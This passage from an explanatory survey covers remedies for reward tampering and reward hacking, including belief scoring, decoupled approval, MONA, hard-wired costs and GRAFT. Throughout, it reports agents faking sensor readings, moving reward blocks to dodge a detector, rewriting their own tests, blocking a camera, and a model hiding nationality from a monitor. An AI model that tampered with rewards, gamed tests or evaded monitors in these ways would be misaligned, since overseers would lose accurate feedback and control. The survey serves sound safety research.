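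An agent built to the second design has no incentive to influence the reward function if the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and if its scores depend on the state of the world, not on which function is in force. The first assumption fails if other agents can inspect the function, and the agent might then rewrite it to show them that it is willing to cooperate.

The evidence consists of causal diagrams and small worked examples. Such a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. Everitt and colleagues leave it to later researchers to build practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible.

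#### Scoring what the agent believes

Everitt and colleagues deal with false readings by adopting Bill Hibbard's proposal to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world. After the agent in the corridor presses the sensor button, it still believes it is in A, so it earns no reward. If the agent also plans as if it will keep using its current predictive model, it has no incentive to alter its beliefs.

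The agent's beliefs are difficult to interpret. One model might represent 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function built for the first would reward the opposite behaviour in the second. Even with a fixed model, the agent could look for beliefs that the function misinterprets. A reward function could instead check the agent's whole history and give reward only for three moves to the right, but a designer who knew the correct moves could program them directly.

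### Treating reward as evidence

An agent can also treat its reward as evidence about what the designer wants. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that has a set of candidate utility functions and a probability for each. Each function assigns a value to every state of the world. After each reward, the agent uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the functions that assign the current state a value equal to that reward.

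This change isn't enough on its own. Suppose the corridor's agent is 80% sure that the designer wants it outside and 20% sure that the designer wants it in A. Being in the right place is worth 1, and being in the wrong place is worth 0. In a one-step version of the problem, the agent can either leave or press the sensor button. Pressing always brings a reward of 1, which the agent would take as proof that the designer wants it in A, so it expects a value of 1 from pressing and only 0.8 from leaving. Everitt and Hutter proved that, without a further restriction, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does.

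Their restriction permits an action only if two probabilities agree for every reward r and every state s that the action could lead to:

probability of observing r in s = probability that the true utility of s is r

Pressing fails this test because the agent is certain to observe a 1 in A but thinks there is only a 20% chance that being in A is worth 1. Leaving passes if the agent expects to observe a 1 outside with probability 0.8. For permitted actions, the calculation no longer depends on the observed reward and gives the average utility according to the agent's present beliefs.

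The agent can still learn from rewards. Before it leaves, it expects its later confidence to average the same 80%. Once it is outside, it learns the answer from a reward of 1 or 0.

The designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering, or work out from a neural network's internal states whether the agent has altered its sensors, but must supply the initial probabilities and make sure the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is working. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this robustly. If the agent learned from experience to expect a 1 at the exit with near certainty while its beliefs about the designer stayed at 80%, the rule would prevent it from leaving. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

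Matching predictions don't guarantee an accurate sensor either. A device that set off the sensor at random 20% of the time in A would pass the test. The agent would gain nothing by using it, but the readings would give the agent false information about the designer's wishes. An agent that wants to know those wishes may also use bad methods to learn them. Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

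### Asking about a different action

When an agent gets feedback only on the action it has just taken, an action that corrupts the feedback also corrupts its own score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action taken from the action evaluated. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks a supervisor to score the other. The supervisor's approval score covers the long-term consequences of the queried action, so training treats the score as an immediate reward and sets the discount factor γ to 0.

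Suppose a button in A adds 10 to the supervisor's next score. The supervisor gives 1 for going right and 0 for pressing, and the actor currently chooses each action half the time. The table shows the average scores that reach the learning program.

| Feedback concerns | Going right | Pressing |
|---|---|---|
| The action taken | 1 | 10 |
| A separate query | 6 | 5 |
| A separate query, where the button raises only the scores for pressing | 1 | 5 |

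With separate queries, the agent draws the action it takes independently of the query, so half the scores for each queried action follow a press. The extra 10 from a press therefore raises both averages by 5, and going right keeps its lead of 1. Like a baseline, the corruption leaves the average update unchanged, but it makes individual updates noisier because only some scores include the extra 10.

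The guarantee assumes that tampering shifts the scores for all queries equally, but Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. For example, an assistant might flatter users until they prefer flattery, which would raise the scores only for queries about flattering them. The last row of the table shows the result of such corruption. With these numbers, however, pressing gets a higher average score only if the actor presses more than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a similar effect protects agents that seldom tamper, even where the assumption fails.

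#### An experiment with movable rewards

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the feedback value, so the agent can alter it by pushing a block. An episode counts as tampering if the stored value ever differs from the true one by more than 10.

| Method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
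|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval methods in the table use policy gradients. Asking about a separate action reduced tampering from 26% to 12% with Q-learning, which learns scores for actions.

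Most of the improvement came with the switch to approval. An agent that learns only from the next score has no reason to seek out the blocks, and it tampered only when its route to the apples passed near the blocks. Separate queries then removed most of the remaining tampering. The detector had ended 98% of the episodes of an ordinary agent that it hadn't been trained on, but an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

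The supervisor in these experiments was a network that had already learned the task from uncorrupted rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carries out, over runs of about 100 million steps. The results therefore show that the method works when approval is accurate and plentiful, but obtaining such approval may be the harder problem.

### Rewarding one step at a time

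Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) also train the agent on one step at a time in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The agent maximizes the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Only that estimate accounts for later steps, so the agent has no incentive to prepare a trick that would raise its reward at a later step.

In the corridor, suppose the overseer's estimate is 0.9 times the next cell's value for an agent that always goes right. From C, leaving is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent leaves. Under ordinary training, turning back towards the sensor button was worth 8.1. But for an agent already in A, pressing the button is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 1.729, while going right is worth 0.81. To deter the press, the overseer would have to recognize it and mark it down by more than 0.919.

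Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, with the same feedback for MONA and for ordinary reinforcement learning:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training produced correct but very simple tests that bad code could pass. MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code according to separate, held-out tests. Each method had ten runs.
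- A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed it. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decision. Each method had five runs.
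- An agent in a grid world earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents trained with a long horizon blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes. The one-step agent did not.

Farquhar and colleagues also added noise to the overseer's estimates in the grid world. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but when the horizon was too long, it used the camera trick again.

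The estimate must not depend on what happens after the action. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer with a frozen copy of the decision-maker and rewarded each summary according to the decision that followed. The model learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would use nationality after all. Because the overseer has to approve plans that look good in advance, the agent still has an incentive to make a bad plan look good.

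Single-step hacks also remain possible. The programming model could look up the expected outputs in its own tests and write them directly into its code. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately.

MONA also limits performance, because an overseer can't approve a brilliant move that no human understands, such as the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of early 2025. They intended MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't follow.

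### A fixed cost and a trainable critic

Another approach is to put the reward function where learning can't change it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed this in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In his design, a hard-wired module computes the agent's immediate cost, a reward with the sign reversed. A separate critic learns to predict future costs, and the agent plans actions that keep the total cost low. Barto's 1995 diagram similarly separated a fixed critic from an adaptive one.

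Hard-wiring the reward program prevents an agent from changing how reward is calculated, but the agent can still falsify the input. If the corridor's reward program were on an unalterable chip, the button that gives a reward of 100 for every move would do nothing. The sensor button would still be worth 10, because the chip would receive the same false reading.

Hard-wiring the cost also makes mistakes harder to repair. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the designer could correct a function that mistakenly rewarded rocks, but a hard-wired version would go on rewarding them. Hardware is best suited to costs based on things a simple device can detect, such as a low battery or a collision, and most tasks that people want done are harder to define.

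The critic can still mislead the planner, as it did with the unvisited cell D. Pairs and ensembles of critics reduce such errors, but they don't correct a false cost.

A physical barrier must also withstand the agent's attempts to get round it. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption of the reward process to keep working as agents become more capable, though this is a prediction rather than a measured result. Isolation is still useful against the agents it can contain. For instance, an actor that writes code can't edit a test suite on a computer it has no access to. LeCun's paper proposes an architecture but doesn't test it against an agent that tries to tamper.

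### Confining the lesson to removable parameters

The other remedies try to stop the actor benefiting from tampering. GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning) lets it benefit during training, then deletes the part of the network that learned to tamper. The method adds two sets of new neurons, called adapters, to a frozen language model (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*). A monitor checks each response for cheating.

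1. The model writes responses with both adapters switched on, and the grader rewards them as usual. The monitor doesn't change the rewards.
2. If the monitor doesn't flag a response, both adapters learn from it.
3. If the monitor flags a response, only the "forget" adapter learns from it, with an update twice the normal size.
4. In between, the model practises on a separate task with only the "retain" adapter switched on.
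5. After training, the engineer deletes the forget adapter.

The double-sized update makes up for the update that the retain adapter doesn't get. Without the doubling, flagged behaviour would get less reinforcement than other behaviour, so the monitor would act as a hidden penalty.

#### Why not simply penalize cheating?

A penalty gives the agent an incentive to find cheats that the monitor misses. Suppose the corridor has a sensor button in A that the monitor detects and another in B that it doesn't. If a penalty has made the button in A worthless, B's value is 0.9, and the first press in B gives a TD error of 1 + 0.81 − 0.9 = 0.91. If the agent already relies on the button in A, B's value is 9, and the same press gives a TD error of only 1 + 8.1 − 9 = 0.1, so an agent that can already cheat gains much less from discovering another way.

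Ward and colleagues found this pattern when they used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on an arithmetic puzzle. The model returned both its solution and the function that tested it, so it could rewrite the test. The monitor detected only tests that always passed. With a penalty for such tests, they disappeared, but in about 26% of responses the model still cheated by removing a rule from the test, which the monitor did not detect.

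With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of responses while both adapters were on. With the forget adapter deleted, it cheated in 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. Its solve rate on a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both adapters learned from every response, deleting one still left a cheating rate of about 22%, so most of the benefit came from routing the updates.

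#### Cheats the monitor misses

Undetected cheats update both adapters, so GRAFT doesn't automatically keep them out of the finished model. In the arithmetic puzzle, these cheats never became common, probably because the detectable cheat already earned full reward. This is a weaker result than removing a cheat the model had learned and the monitor had missed.

Smaller experiments offer some evidence of the latter. Ward and colleagues trained a model with 135 million parameters on six simple tasks. One task asked questions such as what colour a banana is and gave extra reward for words like "actually" and "indeed", but the monitor didn't detect "indeed". In some tasks, the model used undetectable cheats throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter still suppressed them. In these experiments, the retain adapter also had some training with a penalty for detected cheats.

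Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations, though they have little evidence for either. The forget adapter may make undetected cheats likely enough that they cause only small updates elsewhere, or its existing features may absorb most of each update.

The method also worked in one supervised experiment, in which Qwen3-32B learned from recorded programming sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and Ward and colleagues labelled a fifth of those. When a prompt told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, most methods had low cheating rates and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Ward and colleagues also point out that refusing to cheat on request may be a fault, since the model is ignoring an instruction.

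#### Limits

Models trained with GRAFT often do worse on the intended task than models trained with a penalty. If the model starts cheating on every attempt, no honest attempts remain to reinforce. The forget adapter may also learn useful skills, which the model loses when the adapter is removed. In two of the six simple tasks, leaving out the separate practice with the retain adapter reduced task performance to almost nothing.

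When only half of the arithmetic prompts allowed cheating, GRAFT did no better than inoculation prompting, a simpler method that adds an instruction during training that cheating is acceptable and removes it afterwards.

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which penalties teach the model to evade the monitor, and they did not measure how often this happens in practice. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, restricts its claims to small models and simple monitors. The reinforcement-learning experiments used fixed rules to detect cheating and tasks that the model completed in a single response. A language model acting as the monitor might make different mistakes, and an agent working over many steps might find ways to influence the monitor.

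### Matching the remedy to the corruption

Some of the remedies can be combined. A designer can score the agent's beliefs with the present reward function, which addresses both edits to the function and false readings. A designer with several monitors can use the most reliable ones for penalties and the rest to route updates. For a language model trained without a world model, the practical choices are to change the feedback or the update and to keep the grader out of the model's reach.

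| Remedy | Corruption it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score plans with the present reward function | Edits to the reward function | False readings, and possible resistance to correction |
| Score the agent's beliefs | False readings | Beliefs that the reward function misinterprets |
| Treat reward as evidence | False rewards that the agent can foresee | How to choose the initial beliefs about the designer |
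| Ask about a separate action | Changes that shift all feedback equally | Actions that raise their own scores |
| MONA | Tampering that takes several steps to pay off | Single-step tampering, and plans that only look good |
| Hard-wire the cost | Edits to the reward function | False readings, and mistakes in the cost itself |
| GRAFT | Cheating that a monitor detects at least in part | Undetected cheats that differ too much from the detected ones |
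| Use several critics | Overrated actions | Any fault in the reward signal |
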